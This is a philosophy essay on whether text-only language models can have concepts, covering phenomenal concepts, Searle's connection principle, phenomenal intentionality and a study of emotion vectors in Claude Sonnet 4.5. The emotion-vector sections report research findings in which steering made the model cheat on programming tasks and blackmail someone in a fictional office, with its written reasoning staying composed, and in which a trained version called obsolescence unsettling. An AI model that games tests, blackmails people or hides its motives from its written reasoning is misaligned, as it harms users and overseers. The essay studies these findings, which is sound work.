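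There are two common explanations of why such a concept would require experience. In the first, having the concept means being able to recognise the experience when it occurs again, and people normally cannot recognise an experience they have never had. In the second, the concept refers to the experience by using a sample of it, as a paint chart uses a patch of paint to stand for a colour.

Applied to a text-only model, the argument would be:

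1. Only those who have experienced red can have the concept of what red is like.
2. A text-only model has never experienced red.
3. A text-only model therefore lacks the concept of what red is like.

The first premise is less secure for networks than for people. Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, notes that defenders of phenomenal concepts often allow exceptions to the requirement of experience. A surgeon might give someone the concept by rearranging their brain, or imaginary Martians might be born with it. Ball therefore states the requirement only for human beings in normal circumstances, which leaves open whether a network could get the concept without the experience. The paint-chart account is easier to extend to networks, because a network without experiences has no sample to use.

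Even if the argument works, its conclusion is narrow. It has no bearing on whether a model has the concept of a prime number or a bridge, since neither concept requires any particular kind of experience. It also does not obviously apply to red as a property of surfaces. Mary could sort red paint from green with an instrument, predict which berries birds will notice and explain why stop signs are red without leaving her room.

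The philosopher Gilbert Harman thought that a blind person lacks the full concept of something's being red. In his view, having that concept requires a readiness to represent things as red as an immediate result of seeing them. But Harman defined this requirement by what the concept does, so a robot with a camera might meet it whether or not it experiences anything.

So the argument would show at most that the model has no concept of what lavender smells like. A gardener born without a sense of smell would also lack that concept, but she could still grow, recognise and sell lavender.

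### The claim that Mary already had the concept

Ball and the philosopher Michael Tye both argued in 2009 that Mary has the relevant concept before she leaves the room. They relied on the philosopher Tyler Burge's example of a man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. When a doctor tells him that this is impossible, the man does not protest that he was using the word for a different disease. He accepts that he was wrong, so his belief must have been about arthritis, and he had that concept because he deferred to other speakers.

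Ball argues that concepts of experience work the same way. People who call certain orange things red and accept correction still have the concept of red, and people who believe that nausea is a kind of pain still have the concept of pain. Mary's understanding of seeing red may be limited in a different way, but she can get the concept from her books and the people she talks to.

Three considerations support this. Before her release, Mary can agree with a visitor that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet play middle C, and they could hardly agree if they were using different concepts. After her release, she can truly say that she used to wonder what it is like to see red but now knows, so she seems to have learned the very thing she wondered about. And if every thought about red experiences involved a new concept, she would suddenly gain a huge amount of knowledge.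 For instance, she would learn that what it is like to see red is not a number, yet this would not surprise her.

A defender of phenomenal concepts could say that people who see colours have two concepts of the experience of red, a public one that Mary also has and a private one that she lacks. Ball replies that nobody is aware of having two sets of thoughts about red. This reply is probably the weakest part of his case, because introspection may be a poor guide to how many concepts a person uses.

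Ball's argument seems to imply that if a text-only model can get the concept of an elm by deferring to people who know about elms, as some philosophers think, it can also get the concept of what red is like by deferring to people who have seen red. A model that cannot defer to anyone may lack both concepts, but its lack of experience would not be the reason.

### Having a concept and mastering it

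In *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, Alter accepts for the sake of argument that Mary has the concept of red experience in her room, but denies that she has mastered it. Someone who has merely heard of prime numbers can believe, on a teacher's word, that there are infinitely many, but could not work this out, however good they were at reasoning, because they have not mastered the concept. According to Alter, Mary's progress consists in mastering the concept of red experience, which normally only experience makes possible.

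Tye had anticipated this reply. Suppose he points to a tree and correctly says it is an elm, going by what others have told him. If he later becomes the world's leading authority on elms and says the same thing, he knows what he knew before and has discovered nothing. Alter answers with an ancient Greek philosopher who learns from a reliable source that matter is energy and only later learns the physics. It seems natural to call that later progress a discovery.

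In *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, Ball objects that the Greek philosopher discovers many new facts as he learns physics, whereas Alter accepts that Mary learns no new fact. Ball also thinks that mastery is too mixed a collection of abilities to explain much. One pianist may play fast but without feeling, and another may improvise brilliantly but be unable to read music. We learn very little about how they play from hearing that neither has mastered the piano. Mastering a concept can similarly involve knowledge, recognition, imagination, reasoning and links to other speakers.

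Both sides agree that Mary in her room lacks something that most people have. Ball's comparison also suggests that it is better to describe what a text-only model can and cannot do than to ask whether it has mastered "red". The model can name red things and draw conclusions from a description of a red light. It cannot pick out a red cup by sight, though a model with a camera might. Of the abilities that Jackson mentions, remembering and imagining how red looks most clearly depend on experience.

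### Searle's connection principle

In the early 1990s, Searle defended a much broader claim, that a state can be about something only if it is conscious or is a disposition to have conscious states. He called this the connection principle. A simplified form of his argument is:

1. Every state that is about something represents it in a particular way, which Searle called its aspectual shape.
2. Only conscious states and dispositions to have them have an aspectual shape.
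3. Every state that is about something is therefore either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

The first premise is plausible for thoughts. Lois Lane can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does, although they are the same man, so her thoughts must represent him in two ways. It is less clear that the premise applies to something as simple as the frog's fly detector.

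The second premise is the controversial one. Searle argued that no unconscious facts about a brain or about behaviour could determine which aspect a state represents. Fodor and Lepore reply in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that his only argument for this is that he cannot think of anything except potential consciousness that would distinguish real aboutness from an imitation. They add that most researchers who explain the mind by unconscious representations find his argument unconvincing, because such explanations have been successful.

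The philosopher Robert Van Gulick thinks that the notion of aspectual shape already assumes consciousness. If it means how something seems to someone, only conscious beings can have states with aspectual shapes. But if it only means that one thing can be represented in two ways, an unconscious system might do that. A language model could have separate activation patterns for Superman and Clark Kent, and steering with the first might make it write about capes, while steering with the second might make it write about newspapers. Searle could reply that only an outside interpreter finds two aspects there. But the difference between the patterns affects what the model does even when nobody is interpreting it, so he would need to argue that this difference does not matter.

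### Phenomenal intentionality theory

Philosophers have since developed related views under the name of phenomenal intentionality theory. They start from cases in which an experience seems to represent something without anyone interpreting it. For example, someone who has the experience of seeing a red cube seems to represent a red cube just by having that experience.

The weak version of the theory is only that some states get their content this way, so unconscious states may also have contents of their own. The moderate version, which most defenders accept, adds that all other content derives at least partly from conscious states. In the strong version, which has few supporters, only conscious states have content.

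One of the main arguments for the moderate version concerns how definite thoughts are:

1. People have thoughts with definite contents. Someone can think about a rabbit and not about a collection of attached rabbit parts.
2. Facts about the brain, behaviour and surroundings do not determine which of these the thought is about, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached rabbit parts.
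3. Thinking about a rabbit feels different from thinking about attached rabbit parts.
4. Conscious experience therefore makes the content definite.

Kripke's version of the problem uses arithmetic. He imagined an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both operations. The rule for even numbers that worked up to 206 and failed at 207 was a real example, because tests on smaller numbers would not have revealed the failure.

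If physical facts leave the content of people's thoughts open, but those thoughts are definite, then something non-physical must make them definite. Physicalists will therefore reject one of these claims. Experience also seems unlikely to solve the problem about arithmetic, because the experience of adding would have to rule out infinitely many other operations, including one that departs from addition at 58, another at 59, and so on.

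The claim that thoughts have their own distinctive feel is also controversial. Defenders ask people to read the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" first as being about going to see relatives and then as being about relatives who come to visit. They say the experience changes even though the words don't. Critics say that only the accompanying images or feelings change. Wilson tried a similar experiment on himself, thinking the thought that George Bush was president while picturing one of Bush's speeches. He had the same thought again after a break and noticed nothing distinctive.

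Figures with a thousand sides and a million sides both look like circles, so a person might picture them identically. If thinking about them still feels different, the difference must come from the thoughts. But someone who notices no difference can still work out that one figure has a thousand times as many sides as the other, which seems enough to show that they have two concepts.

### Unconscious and abstract thought

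A sleeping gardener still believes that lavender needs sun. Searle would say that her belief is a disposition to think this consciously. Some defenders of the strong version say that, strictly speaking, the belief has no content while she sleeps.

Searle's answer works less well for a man who sincerely thinks he has no prejudice against women but consistently treats them as less capable than men. We would naturally say that he has an unconscious sexist belief, although the conscious thoughts he is disposed to have contradict it. His behaviour seems better evidence of what he believes than his conscious thoughts are.

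Psychologists also explain speech and vision by processes that never become conscious, such as working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Searle denied that states in these processes are about anything. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether such states count as mental. Some defenders of phenomenal intentionality agree with cognitive scientists about what the states do and which things in the world they respond to, and disagree only about whether that amounts to real content. If they are right, finding out that a language model is unconscious would change what philosophers should conclude from probing and steering results, but not the results themselves.

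Thoughts about democracy or square roots are often conscious, but the words and mental images that accompany them seem too limited to determine what they mean. Some philosophers answer that such thoughts have a rich feel of their own. Brian Loar thought instead that much of their content comes from their connections with other thoughts, and that this network ultimately gets its content from experience.

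Loar's answer is easier to believe, but it brings the theory close to Harnad's view that a limited number of directly grounded words can support a whole dictionary. Most words would then get their meaning through connections to other words, and a text-only model has many such connections. A defender of the theory has to explain why the directly grounded words must be grounded in conscious experience, when unconscious contact with the world through a camera might be enough.

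The moderate version also allows unconscious states to have derived content. For Uriah Kriegel, an unconscious state is about lavender if a perfectly rational interpreter who knew all the relevant facts would be disposed to interpret it that way. An unconscious language model could then have many states about the world, although all their meaning would be derived rather than original.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

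Fear is a harder case than red or rabbits. Someone who knew everything about its causes and effects but had never felt it would seem to be missing something important. The philosopher Alvin Goldman says the same about disappointment and thinks a person who felt it for the first time would learn something, as Mary does. But fear also affects what people notice, prefer and do, and a network might reproduce these effects without feeling anything.

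Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They chose 171 emotion words, including "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character who felt that emotion. The researchers recorded the model's activations from the fiftieth token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should have been clear. They then averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which is similar to taking the difference between two centroids.

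The resulting vectors also contained information unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers found the directions that accounted for half the variation in the model's activations on emotionally neutral texts, and removed those directions from the vectors.

The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asked for help getting more. Raising the dose in the message from safe to life-threatening made the "terrified" vector more active in the model's later layers. The user expressed no fear, and only the number changed, so the vector seems to have tracked the danger of the situation.

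The vectors' arrangement resembled what psychologists find in people, with fear near anxiety and joy near excitement. The direction along which the vectors varied most accounted for 26% of the variation and roughly separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. The next accounted for 15% and roughly separated intense emotions from calm ones. For the 45 words that people had also rated, positions along these directions correlated with the ratings at 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. The researchers were not surprised, because even simple word vectors might show a similar structure. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence about anything except how people write about emotions.

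The effects on behaviour are more informative. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model pairs of activities and asked which it would prefer. The 64 activities ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone cheat elderly people out of their savings. They used the answers to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. They then steered the model with an emotion vector while it processed the words for half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, a gain of 212 points would raise that rate to about 77%, and a loss of 303 would lower it to about 15%.

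Other vectors affected more serious behaviour. Steering towards "desperate" made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, and to blackmail someone in a fictional office. Steering towards "calm" made both less likely. The blackmail tests used an early version of the model, and the released version rarely blackmails anyone. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, the desperate vector sometimes increased cheating while the model's written reasoning stayed composed.

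Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions". They state that their results do not show that the model feels anything, and that they did not investigate whether a language model could have subjective experience.

### Feeling fear and representing it

A frightened person has much that the vector lacks. Her heart beats faster and her hormone levels change. Her fear usually lasts for a while, so it can affect how she reads a cheerful sentence. The fear is also her own, she experiences it from one point of view, and it feels like something to her.

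These differences do not all matter equally. A brain in a vat has no racing heart, but many people would expect it to feel fear if it received the right signals. How long an emotion lasts may also be a poor test for a language model. People carry a mood forward in continuing brain activity, but a model can use its activations for earlier words whenever they are relevant. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to find a lasting emotional state, even in characters who hid their feelings or talked about something else. It did much better than chance on test conversations similar to its training data. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion, so the researchers did not trust it. They allow that a lasting state might exist in a form their methods missed.

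The same vectors respond to fear in the assistant that the model plays in conversation, in the user and in people in stories. We would expect this of a concept of fear, which a thinker can apply to anybody, more than of fear itself, since people can read about a frightened character without becoming frightened. The study is therefore better evidence that the model has something like the concept of fear than that it is ever afraid. People and animals can also have one without the other. A mouse may feel fear without being able to think about other creatures' fear, and a novelist can write about a terrified sailor while feeling calm.

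A novelist's concept of desperation does not usually make her cheat at her work. But when researchers amplify the pattern that represents a desperate character in the model, the assistant also behaves more desperately. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose understanding of a character affects how he acts. The comparison fits the behaviour well, but actors have feelings of their own, so it cannot show whether the model has any.

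Researchers could test how separate a model's representation of someone else's desperation is from its own behaviour by having it read about a desperate stranger and then giving it an impossible programming task. If it cheated more often than after a story about a calm stranger, representing someone else's desperation would be enough to change its behaviour. If it did not, something in the model must normally prevent that representation from affecting what it does. Neither result would show whether desperation feels like anything to the model.

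### Uncertainty about a system's experience

Asking the model whether it has experiences would not settle the question either. Sofroniew and colleagues compared an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had only learned to predict text, with the finished one. When asked how it felt about Anthropic possibly withdrawing it, the earlier version said it had no personal desires or fears about its existence. Further training changed the answer, and the finished version said that, if it had something like continuous experience, there was something unsettling about becoming obsolete. Either answer might be true, but both versions had learned from human writing how such questions are usually answered, so their answers are poor evidence of whether they have experiences.

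If nobody knows whether a system has experiences, nobody knows whether it has phenomenal concepts, assuming these exist. A model may be able to predict what people will say about fear without knowing what fear is like, or it may know what it is like to be in a state that people have no word for. This uncertainty does not extend to concepts of bridges or prime numbers unless all meaning depends on consciousness.

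Someone who accepts the connection principle needs evidence that a system is neither conscious nor capable of becoming so before they can deny that it has any concepts. If the system writes an original proof that seems to require thinking about numbers, they must conclude either that it may be conscious or that it produced the proof without thinking about numbers.
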